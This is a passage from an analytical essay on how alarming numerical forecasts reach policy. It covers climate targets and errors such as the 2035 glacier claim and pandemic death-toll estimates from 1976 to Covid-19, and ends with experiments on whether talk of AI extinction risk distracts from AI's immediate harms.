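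By then researchers could also translate the limit into emissions. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a maximum total. For a better than two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, the experts put that total at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 790 billion after allowing for other influences on the climate. Governments can divide such a budget among years and countries. They were already building the limit into emissions targets and laws, so it had reached the third level of use.

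### Whether a rough start makes the limit arbitrary

Pielke calls the target arbitrary, and he is right that no scientific finding distinguishes 2°C from 1.9°C or 2.2°C. Knutti and colleagues, who are climate scientists, similarly describe the limit as a compromise between what seemed possible and what seemed desirable. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office has compared the target to a speed limit. The danger at any speed depends on the road and the driver, but a separate limit for every case would be unworkable, so officials use judgement to pick a simple number.

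Where a limit came from matters less than the reasons people now have for keeping it. Those reasons were much better in 2015 than in 1975. Knutti and colleagues report, for instance, that very hot days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C. Such findings show that damage increases steeply, which supports a strict limit but doesn't determine exactly where it should be. Governments tightened the target after the review, so it wasn't arbitrary in the more worrying sense of being kept whatever the research showed.

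This defence doesn't work for a p(doom). People can find good reasons for a limit after choosing it, but a 20 percent chance of extinction is an estimate, and good reasons for worrying about AI wouldn't make the number correct.

### The range that hardly moved for forty years

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 an American expert panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had two main climate models to work with. One gave about 2°C and the other about 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree for error on each side, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC used the same range in its first three assessments.

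In 1998 van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley called the range an "anchoring device" in science for policy. They argued that scientists had kept the same numbers for two decades, while knowledge of the climate changed dramatically, by changing what the numbers meant. For example, a range that began as the spread of two models plus a margin could later serve as a summary of expert judgement. The best guess could also change while the ends of the range stayed the same, as it did when it fell from 3°C in 1979 to 2.5°C in 1990.

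Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought this stability was useful because modellers, economists and negotiators could each use the range in their own way and still understand one another. Lahn, in *Boundary objects*, treats it as a good example of how complicated model results become simple enough for policy. Unlike the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the range is a social anchor. It gives a group a shared reference point for discussion, whether or not it biases anyone's private estimate.

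The climate scientist Andrew Dessler rejects the idea that uncertainty about climate sensitivity stayed the same after the 1970s. In an explainer that Skeptical Science republished, he argues that Charney's panel knew so little that its range should have been far wider. He says scientists later learned a great deal about sensitivity but also about how much the early range had left out, and the two roughly cancelled out.

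Both explanations could be partly true, and the IPCC's later revisions give some support to each. In 2007 it raised the bottom of the range to 2°C and gave 3°C as the most likely value. In 2013 it went back to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate because, as Warren Pearce (2013) noted, different lines of evidence disagreed. The 2007 change shows that the range could change when the evidence changed. The return to exactly 1.5 to 4.5°C looks more like attachment to a familiar range, although there was a scientific reason for it.

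The estimated range for climate sensitivity began to narrow substantially in 2020, when a large team combined evidence from physical processes, temperature records and ancient climates. Values below 2°C were hard to reconcile with any of the three, and the cold of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. The team gave a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Undorf (2022) notes that the team described some of its choices of method as "unavoidably subjective", but the team also tested how much those choices affected the result. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the Charney panel's. Its best estimate was 3°C, the middle of the panel's range.

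The width matters to governments because it decides what a temperature limit requires. As a good approximation, every doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of warming, *S*. Starting from 280 parts per million, the concentration that would eventually warm the world by 2°C is:

280 × 2^(2/*S*)

| Sensitivity (*S*) | Carbon dioxide that eventually brings 2°C |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C (bottom of the old range) | 706 parts per million |
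| 2.5°C (bottom of the new range) | 488 |
| 3°C (best estimate) | 444 |
| 4°C (top of the new range) | 396 |
| 4.5°C (top of the old range) | 381 |

The EU's 1996 ceiling of 550 parts per million was consistent with its two-degree limit only if climate sensitivity was about 2°C, near the low end of the old range. If sensitivity was at the top of that range, the world passed the safe concentration around 2006. These calculations leave out other greenhouse gases.

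In 2010, American officials built the range directly into policy. To judge the costs and benefits of federal regulations, they needed a value for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Their calculation used a probability distribution fitted to the IPCC's 2007 figures for climate sensitivity instead of a single number, so the results included the small chance of very high warming.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues warned in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement drew attention to expected outcomes, which then became "anchored via numerical estimates in the minds of policy-makers". Officials might therefore neglect the extremes. High climate sensitivity is one such extreme, and it still matters. In May 2026 the scenario researcher Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that, although researchers had stopped considering the highest emissions scenario,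 nobody could rule out the warming associated with it, because warming also depends on climate sensitivity.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" if they kept retreating at the present rate. Hundreds of millions of people rely on meltwater from these glaciers. Rosenthal (2010), in *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*, wrote that the date was much quoted and had caused "enormous consternation".

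In 1999 the journalist Fred Pearce reported in New Scientist, based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain, that glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010) explains that the campaign group WWF repeated the date in a report, and the IPCC took it from that report. By then the claim covered the whole Himalaya, and "could" had become a very high likelihood. Science 2.0's *Himalayan Hype* fairly points out that the IPCC relied on press accounts of Hasnain's claims, not on anything he had published.

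The IPCC's authors and reviewers could have caught the error in the claim that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The next sentence contradicted it, projecting that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. Published measurements were also available. *The IPCC's 2035 prediction about Himalayan glaciers* (Cook, 2010) cites a 2006 study which found that glaciers in western China had lost 4.5 percent of their area in 50 years, or about 0.09 percent a year. To vanish between 2007 and 2035, glaciers would have to lose about 3.6 percent of their original area each year, some 40 times as much. The study covered a somewhat different region, and the melting was speeding up, but a gap that large should have made someone look for the claim's source.

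People outside the IPCC noticed the error first. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010) credits the American climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon, who had written about it on his blog in December 2009. Vaughan (2010), in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*, reported that a January article in New Scientist, the magazine that had first published the date, then revealed the interview as the source.

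The IPCC withdrew its support about a week later, nearly three years after its report came out. In a statement on 20 January, the IPCC (2010) said the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates", and its leaders regretted that the authors hadn't applied the panel's standards of evidence properly. The panel identified the paragraph and a second place where part of it appeared, but didn't mention 2035 or offer a better date. It was right to defend the broader conclusion that glaciers would lose ice faster during the century, because that conclusion had never depended on the date.

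Politicians and journalists quoted the 2035 date and based arguments on it, but no government seems to have put it in a rule or a budget. The error mostly damaged the IPCC's reputation, and India's environment minister was among the panel's critics. The IPCC later accepted an outside review of its procedures and adopted a formal process for correcting errors.

### Gore's ice-free Arctic

Al Gore, the former American vice-president, shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. On 14 December 2009 he told the Copenhagen climate conference that some models suggested a 75 percent chance that the Arctic "could be" completely free of ice during some summer months within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

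Maslowski told The Times of London almost immediately that he didn't know how Gore had arrived at the figure and would never estimate a likelihood so exactly. He had been talking about a nearly ice-free Arctic and expected some ice to remain beyond 2020. Gore's office replied that Maslowski had given 75 percent as a "ballpark figure" in a conversation several years before. Under either account, Gore had presented a casual risk figure as a result from climate models.

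The period Gore gave ended with the summer of 2016. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when it has less than a million square kilometres of sea ice. The yearly minimum was about 5.1 million square kilometres in 2009, fell to a record low of about 3.4 million in 2012, and was roughly 4 to 5 million in each summer from 2014 to 2016. The ice was well below its 1980s level, but the Arctic was still far from ice-free.

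This counts against the 75 percent estimate but doesn't disprove it, because an event with that probability fails to happen one time in four. Someone who had put the chance at 5 percent would have given the actual outcome a probability of 95 percent, nearly four times Gore's 25 percent. Gore's number was at least specific enough to check, unlike most of the extinction odds. It was widely quoted, mostly by his opponents after it failed, and doesn't appear to have affected any policy.

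### Twelve years

In October 2018 the IPCC published the special report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested in Paris. In the report's computer-modelled pathways that keep warming to about that level, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030, with a middle range of 40 to 60 percent, and reach net zero around 2050.

The Guardian's headline was that we had 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe. The paper had subtracted 2018 from 2030 and presented a milestone on the way to a temperature goal as a deadline for avoiding disaster. CAN Europe (2018), a coalition of climate campaigners, stayed closer to the original that same day, saying the goal was still possible but needed a rapid and far-reaching shift across the economy.

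The number became more frightening in speeches. In January 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told business leaders at Davos that, according to the IPCC, people were less than 12 years away from being unable to undo their mistakes. The same week Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, said the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

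Yet she was more careful in writing. The Green New Deal resolution that she and Senator Ed Markey introduced that February gives the needed reduction as 40 to 60 percent from 2010 levels by 2030, with net zero by 2050. It applies the range to all greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone, but keeps the dates, the baseline and the temperature goal. Sanders's data centre bill quotes Hinton with similar restraint. People may have more time to check a figure when drafting legislation than when speaking on a stage.

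In 2019 Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that setting a climate deadline is dangerous. Climate change gets worse gradually, so a single date misrepresents it. If the date passes and the world carries on, people may conclude either that the warning was false or that it is too late to act. A sense of emergency could also make risky measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, look necessary. The researchers wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

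Jim Skea, who helped to lead the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, told the Associated Press that it did not say there were 12 years left to save the world, and that there was "no cliff edge". Myles Allen, who helped to write it, asked protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030.

Delay makes later emissions cuts steeper, which is a good argument for a 2030 target. The experts in the earlier UN review found that staying below 2°C would require further cuts of about 3 percent a year after 2030 if countries cut emissions promptly, and about 6 percent if they delayed. The 1.5°C goal leaves even less room for delay, and governments that have promised to reach it need intermediate dates. Asayama and colleagues could accept most of this argument, but it doesn't justify telling people that catastrophe begins when the target is missed.

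The slogan was used only in argument, but the pathways behind it also informed legislation. In June 2019 Britain changed its legal target for 2050 from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero, after advice from an official committee that had drawn on the IPCC report.

### Who corrected the figures, and how fast

| Figure | Where it began | Furthest level of use | Who corrected or revised it | Time taken |
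|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C limit | Rough reasoning by several people from 1975 | Built into targets and laws | Governments, after an expert review | Five years from Cancun to Paris |
| Sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5°C | Expert panel, 1979 | Built into cost calculations | IPCC, using new research | 42 years to a lasting change |
| Glaciers gone by 2035 | Interview, 1999 | Argued from | Outside scientists and journalists, then the IPCC | Nearly three years after the IPCC report |
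| Ice-free Arctic, 75% | Disputed conversation | Quoted | The scientist Gore had named | About a day |
| Twelve years | Headline about IPCC pathways, 2018 | Argued from | IPCC authors and other academics | A few months |

Gore's figure was corrected fastest because he had named his source, who could answer reporters. The glacier date took much longer to correct, even though it was a plainer mistake. Once it appeared in an IPCC report, most readers had no reason to trace it back to a magazine interview. A standing assessment body can make a bad number harder to catch by giving it authority, much as an economics journal did for the p(doom) values on PauseAI's list.

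Because the IPCC had issued the 2035 date, it could also clearly withdraw it. Anyone who still cites the date can be shown an official statement that identifies the faulty paragraph. No such statement is possible for Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, because no institution issued it and only Hinton can retract it. The IPCC also reassessed climate sensitivity every few years, whether or not the subject was in the news, so it could adopt a better estimate when one finally became available.

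It was less effective against figures that other people made from its work. Individual authors objected to the twelve-year deadline, but their remarks spread less widely than the headline. Van der Sluijs (2010) argued after the glacier affair that more reliable reports were essential but wouldn't fix the main weakness of seeking consensus, which is that it gives too little attention to scientific and political disagreement.

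## Pandemic figures that reached policy

Governments have far less time to respond to a new disease than to climate change. Officials may have to order vaccines or close schools within weeks of hearing a predicted death toll, before any standing body like the IPCC could assess it. They also learn within a year or two how accurate the prediction was, which makes past pandemics and false alarms good cases for studying how governments use frightening numbers.

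### One million Americans

In early 1976 an influenza virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected several hundred army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Investigators didn't find it spreading anywhere else, but on 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote to the White House budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

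*Cooper Endorses*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study for Mathews's successor, traces how the claim grew in five days. On 10 March a panel of vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Members later recalled thinking of chances such as 2 or 20 percent. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and gave the 1918 death toll, but did not predict how deadly the new virus would be. Mathews treated the pandemic as certain and as severe as 1918, and he doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled since then.

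The arithmetic was roughly right. Sencer's memo put the 1918 toll at more than 400 deaths per 100,000 Americans, or at least 850,000 in a population of 213 million. The problem was Mathews's assumption that 1918 would repeat. Panel members expected antibiotics to hold down the death rate, and the virus had been mild when doctors last saw it in the 1920s. A repeat required the virus both to spread and to be as severe as in 1918. If each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500, and if each had a 20 percent chance, it was 1 in 25.

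Nobody asked the panel for these numbers. When Mathews asked an official for the probability, the official said "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean that the probability was above zero and decided that was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a chance of 2 or 5 percent had seemed too small to spend money on.

*Reflections*, a later chapter of the same study, reports that Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to give a number. Many of the scientists thought it unprofessional to state a personal judgement as a percentage, especially in front of laymen who might misunderstand it. Neustadt and Fineberg think the refusal did harm, because two experts who give different numbers have to explain why they differ. One weakness in their evidence is that the advisers recalled their private odds after the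 pandemic had failed to appear, and may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

The million figure probably persuaded few people. Mathews had already concluded that the government must act when he wrote the note to the man who controlled the money. President Gerald Ford received Sencer's memo and, from Mathews, a new history of the 1918 pandemic. One of Ford's aides remembered thinking that the White House couldn't reject the memo because it would leak. On 24 March Ford told reporters that no one knew how serious the threat was, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

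The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December after finding an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision to vaccinate, which they helped carry out, but concede that starting because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves "serious question and debate". They complain that a member of the secretary's staff invoked the 1918 pandemic after the CDC had deliberately played it down, although Sencer's own memo had included the 1918 death toll among its opening facts.

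Newspapers also misreported the programme's cost as $1.9 billion, which was the size of the whole spending bill that contained it, and Sencer and Millar say that the public went on believing this. Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009) quoted Mathews's sentence, which came from an internal note to one official, as a public declaration by "the U.S." and dated it to February.

### Five million or 150 million

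On 29 September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a British public health doctor, to coordinate its work on influenza. The H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing people in Asia, though it rarely spread from person to person. CIDRAP's *UN names global coordinator flu threats* (2005) reported that at his first news conference Nabarro was nearly certain a pandemic would come soon and said it could kill between 5 million and 150 million people.

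University of Oxford's *3rd Year Week 2 MT05*, a teaching copy of a BBC report, quotes him as believing that the next few months' work would decide whether the world moved "in the direction of 150 or in the direction of five". His range therefore described, at least in part, the difference that preparation could make, but news reports mostly carried the 150 million figure.

The World Health Organization (WHO), where Nabarro had worked, backed away from the figure the next day. *U.N. health agency* (2005), an Associated Press story published by News On 6, reported the WHO's view that nobody could estimate the toll, although the agency had told countries to prepare for up to 7.4 million deaths. "You could pick almost any number," a WHO spokesman said. The press then presented the planning figure as a forecast. Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths* described 2 to 7.4 million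 deaths as a "reasonable working forecast", and Fox News' *WHO allays bird flu fears revising epidemic predictions* called 7.4 million a more realistic estimate.

The two figures mostly reflect different past pandemics. The WHO had based its range on the relatively mild 1957 pandemic. The 1918 pandemic killed up to 50 million people when the world's population was about 1.8 billion. By 2005 the population was about 6.5 billion, so the same death rate would have meant up to 180 million deaths. Nabarro's upper figure was a plausible toll for a repeat of 1918, but neither it nor the WHO's range accounted for the probability that H5N1 would start spreading between people at all. Larry Brilliant surveyed experts that same autumn to estimate that probability.

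On the day Nabarro spoke, the US Senate voted to add $3.9 billion for pandemic preparations, so his range can't have prompted the proposal. In November President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $3.8 billion in December, after arguing over how much to spend at once and whether to cut other programmes to pay for it. Officials planned with their own scenarios, which ran from about 209,000 American deaths in a moderate pandemic to 1.9 million in one like 1918. Nabarro's figure of 150 million may have helped keep the subject in the news, but it doesn't seem to have determined any of these amounts.

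### Britain's reasonable worst case

H5N1 never became a pandemic, but governments' plans for it were ready when a different virus, H1N1 swine flu, appeared in Mexico in April 2009. British planners worked with a reasonable worst case, which is an assumption about how bad an event could plausibly be rather than a forecast. Hospitals use it to decide what to prepare for.

The calculation multiplies the number of people who fall ill by the share of them who die:

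| Worst case | Population falling ill | Deaths among the ill | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan, 2007 | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 |
| Revised, July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
| Revised, September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |

Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, gave reporters the figure of 65,000 deaths on 16 July. The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* included his statement that it was not a prediction. The Times first reported that "at least" 63,000 people would die, then changed this to "up to", as Avian Flu Diary (2009) recorded that day. Walsh (2009), the BBC's medical correspondent, admitted in a blog post that evening, *Time for concern, not panic*, that journalists who are given a range tend to go for the extremes. When advisers cut the worst case in September, an article described the old number as "predictions" that were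 unlikely to come true, as News Sniffer's *Swine flu death estimate lowered* shows.

By 18 March 2010 the virus had killed 457 people in Britain. The Independent concluded in *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* that the warnings had been "far too pessimistic". Judging a worst case by the actual toll is unfair, because a worst case is supposed to be higher than what usually happens. A better objection is that this worst case may have been too unlikely to plan around. In the official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Deirdre Hine (2010) found that planners had set every input at its own reasonable worst, which makes the combination less likely with each added input. If each of three inputs has a 1-in-10 chance of being that bad, and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. People she interviewed agreed that the word "reasonable" wrongly suggested a fairly likely event.

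Hine also found that the government had given the public nothing to compare the worst case with. Early models were unreliable because many infections were too mild for anyone to count. After the first wave, forecasts of the second became very accurate, but the government never used them publicly and kept quoting planning assumptions. She wanted officials to regularly publish their best estimates of spread and deaths instead.

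The 65,000 figure came too late to explain Britain's large vaccine order. Ministers chose on 11 May to aim for enough vaccine for everyone and confirmed the decision on 17 June, a month before Donaldson's briefing. Earlier planning had more influence. In 2007 Britain had signed contracts that let it buy up to 132 million doses, two for every person. *What the media have done to swine flu* (London Review of Books, 2009) argued that this "worst-case philosophy" had created a preference for emergency vaccines better suited to a virus like that of 1918 than to swine flu.

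Hine declined to criticise ministers for buying vaccine against a virus whose severity they didn't know. They told her that buying enough for everyone was the only choice they felt comfortable making. But she found that they had first made that choice without seeing a full set of options, and that one manufacturer had refused a clause that would have let Britain cancel its order. The government eventually took about 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from that company. The £1.2 billion also includes about £655 million for preparedness, some of which bought drugs that Britain could keep for a future pandemic.

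The national plan was only loosely tied to its worst-case figure. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gave 750,000 deaths as the worst case but told local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 and to expect national help beyond that. Hine warned that it would be unsatisfactory for a plan to imply readiness for many thousands more deaths than local services could handle.

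### Half a million deaths if nobody responded

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour on their own, which they called unlikely. In their model 81 percent of people caught the virus and about 0.9 percent of those infected died. For 65 million people, those rates give about 470,000 deaths, close to the model's result for Great Britain.

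The researchers also modelled government policies, one of which combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. Report 9 shows this policy cutting deaths by about half under most assumptions, which would still have left roughly 250,000 dead in Britain and many more patients than intensive care could treat. That figure probably mattered more to ministers than the estimate for doing nothing, because nobody in government was proposing to do nothing, but some had hoped that such limited measures would be enough.

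On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with a lockdown now in place, British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The next day Deborah Birx, the physician coordinating the White House's response to the virus, told reporters that the British had adjusted their number from half a million to 20,000. Ferguson replied that he had not revised his view of how deadly the virus was. He had estimated deaths under two different policies, but Birx left out the policies and treated the second figure as a correction of the first.

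When President Donald Trump extended the national distancing guidelines on 29 March, he kept the condition, citing 2.2 million deaths "if we did nothing", and suggested that holding the toll to 100,000 would be a very good job. But he was now using the number as a standard for judging the government's response. That standard is generous, because almost any response would result in fewer deaths than doing nothing.

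Report 9 probably affected policy more gradually than its fame suggests. Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day it came out and announced a lockdown a week later. But the British government's page for the report says that the modelling had already informed policy "in recent weeks". On 3 March, the government's scientific advisers had considered an earlier Imperial paper on the same kinds of measures, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020).

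Ministers had known the essential numbers for longer still. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of people could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, yet February was "a lost month". If 80 percent of 67 million people were infected, about 480,000 would die at the fatality rate that Imperial later used. A very similar figure could therefore have been calculated before Report 9, but the numbers already available had not led to a lockdown. By mid-March, hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, and better data had arrived on how many patients needed intensive care. These developments may have done more than the headline number to make ministers act.

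### Testing a forecast that people acted on

Imperial forecast that about 510,000 people would die if nobody responded to the pandemic, but people did respond. The smaller number who died therefore neither refutes nor confirms the forecast, although critics often conclude from it that Imperial was wrong.

Ferguson's estimate of fewer than 20,000 deaths can still be tested, because it assumed a lockdown and one happened. The estimate was much too low. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, reported that the British toll had passed 40,000 by June. The United Kingdom recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). Since so many died despite several lockdowns and a vaccine, half a million deaths without any response is fairly believable.

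Another model, described in SPS's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, projected 350,000 deaths in an unmitigated British epidemic. That is almost a third lower than Imperial's figure, but it would not justify doing nothing. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, released code that lets others reproduce the report's tables. Successfully rerunning it confirms the calculations but not the assumptions behind them.

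The number of lives the response saved is harder to estimate. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate of 3.1 million in 11 countries by early May, including 470,000 in the UK. The estimate comes from another Imperial model, which attributed falls in transmission to government measures. The model can't easily separate people who stayed at home because of an order from those who would have done so anyway.

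UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies that found lockdowns cut Covid deaths by only about 3 percent on average. The review mainly compared strict rules with milder ones, while Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people made no changes at all, even voluntary ones. Both figures could be right if frightened people would have avoided each other anyway, because lockdown orders could then have added little.

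Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive could claim that people prevented it by acting on the warning. That defence holds only if the response was large enough and early enough to explain the difference. Vaccination doesn't explain the outcome in 1976, because about a fifth of Americans had the vaccine and the virus didn't spread among the rest of them or in countries that vaccinated nobody. British vaccination didn't keep the 2009 toll to 457 either, because it began only in late October, after months in which most cases had been mild.

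### Gates's warning and Musk's reassurance

Citing epidemiologists, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the Munich Security Conference in February 2017 that a fast-moving airborne pathogen could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year, and that there was a "reasonable probability" of such an outbreak within 10 to 15 years. Two years earlier he had described a computer simulation in which a virus like that of 1918 killed about 33 million people. The figure therefore had a method behind it, but Gates gave his Munich audience only the number and a vague probability.

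Journalists reported the speech, but people cited Gates's warnings much more after 2020, some as foresight and others as supposed proof that he had planned the pandemic. Government policy changed little between the speech and 2020. The main new effort, an international fund to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, had begun a month before the speech with money from Gates's foundation and several governments. In 2018 the Trump administration dissolved the White House team responsible for global health security.

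Covid-19 arrived less than three years after Gates spoke. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is half the toll he warned of, over twice the time. The exact event he described hasn't happened, but the 10 to 15 years he gave for it aren't over. His warning that governments should prepare for a pandemic was still sound, and he did more to act on it with his money than anyone else did through policy.

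On 19 March 2020, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that "based on current trends" there would probably be close to zero new cases in the US "too" by the end of April. The prediction was wrong within weeks. American cases had risen several-fold in the week before his tweet, so he can't have meant the American trend. The "too" suggests that he was extrapolating from China, which had just reported no new domestic infections. But China had shut down whole cities to get that result. Musk left out that condition, much as Birx left one out a week later, and in his case the omission made the danger look smaller.

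At the end of April the United States was confirming more than 25,000 new cases a day. Reporters have cited Musk's tweet mostly as a famous mistake. It doesn't seem to have changed federal policy, since Trump extended the distancing guidelines ten days after Musk posted it. In May, Musk defied a local order to keep Tesla's California factory closed and threatened to move the company's headquarters. He won that dispute, but his leverage came from the jobs rather than his forecast.

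### The price of each mistake

A government can err by acting on an inflated figure or by dismissing a sound one. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact, and the calculations often supported them. Suppose that vaccination would have prevented 100,000 deaths in a repeat of 1918. If the chance of a repeat was 1 in 25, the $137 million programme would have saved an expected 4,000 lives, at about $34,000 each. If the chance was 1 in 2,500, it would have saved an expected 40, at $3.4 million each. In 1976, $34,000 per life would have been a bargain and $3.4 million very expensive. This leaves out the lives saved in a milder pandemic and the harm from side effects, but it shows how much the programme's value depended on the odds, which the government never asked its advisers to give.

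Officials could also have hedged by stockpiling the vaccine. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the vaccine panel, asked in effect what evidence would make them stockpile it instead of injecting it. CDC staff had rejected stockpiling because air travellers could spread influenza across the country quickly, while a vaccine takes two weeks to give protection. This was a serious objection, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that only the manufacturing decision was urgent. Sencer had combined that decision with mass vaccination, so when the virus did not reappear over the summer, Ford had no agreed reason to wait, and Cooper was still telling him that a pandemic was possible.

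British ministers made the opposite mistake in February 2020. They could have expanded testing and prepared hospitals at modest cost while they waited for better evidence, and the virus was spreading so fast that every week mattered. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48 percent.

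Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the 23,000 figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that nobody counted these deaths. The inquiry's chair did qualify the figure with "the evidence suggests", but NDTV's headline omits the qualifier and states that the delay led to 23,000 excess deaths.

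## Whether the figures shift governance priorities

A casual risk figure can influence a government without appearing in any rule or budget, because officials who have heard it may spend more time on one danger and less on others. Critics of extinction odds say this shift has already happened. Most of the evidence suggests it has not, but that evidence comes from members of the public, local officials and counts of documents, and none of it isolates the effect of a percentage.

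### What would count as distortion

A figure distorts priorities if it shifts them in a way the evidence doesn't justify. The shift can be measured against what priorities would have been if nobody had heard the figure, or if everyone had heard it with its qualifiers. Suppose a legislature would spend $10 million on research into losing control of AI if it had heard no odds, $25 million after hearing Hinton's odds with their horizon, their condition and his remark that they are a guess, and $30 million after hearing only "20 percent". The bare figure adds $20 million, of which $5 million comes from the missing qualifiers. The whole increase is distortion if a careful review would have supported $10 million, but if it would have supported $40 million, the bare figure has moved the budget closer to the right amount, though for a poor reason.

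Nobody can observe what a legislature would have done if it had never heard the risk figures, and the timing of events does little to isolate their effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and warnings of extinction became prominent the following spring. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Members of Congress may have been reacting to the warnings, to the chatbot or to both.

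It is just as hard to say how much attention to extinction risk the evidence would justify. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent will think almost any amount of attention is warranted, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think most of that attention is wasted. People who argue about whether extinction talk is a distraction are therefore often disagreeing about how large the risk is.

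Researchers have mostly tested a narrower claim, called the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI extinction draws concern away from the harms AI is causing now.

### An experiment with headlines

The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

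Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, modest changes of 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range.

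If the same headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
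| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

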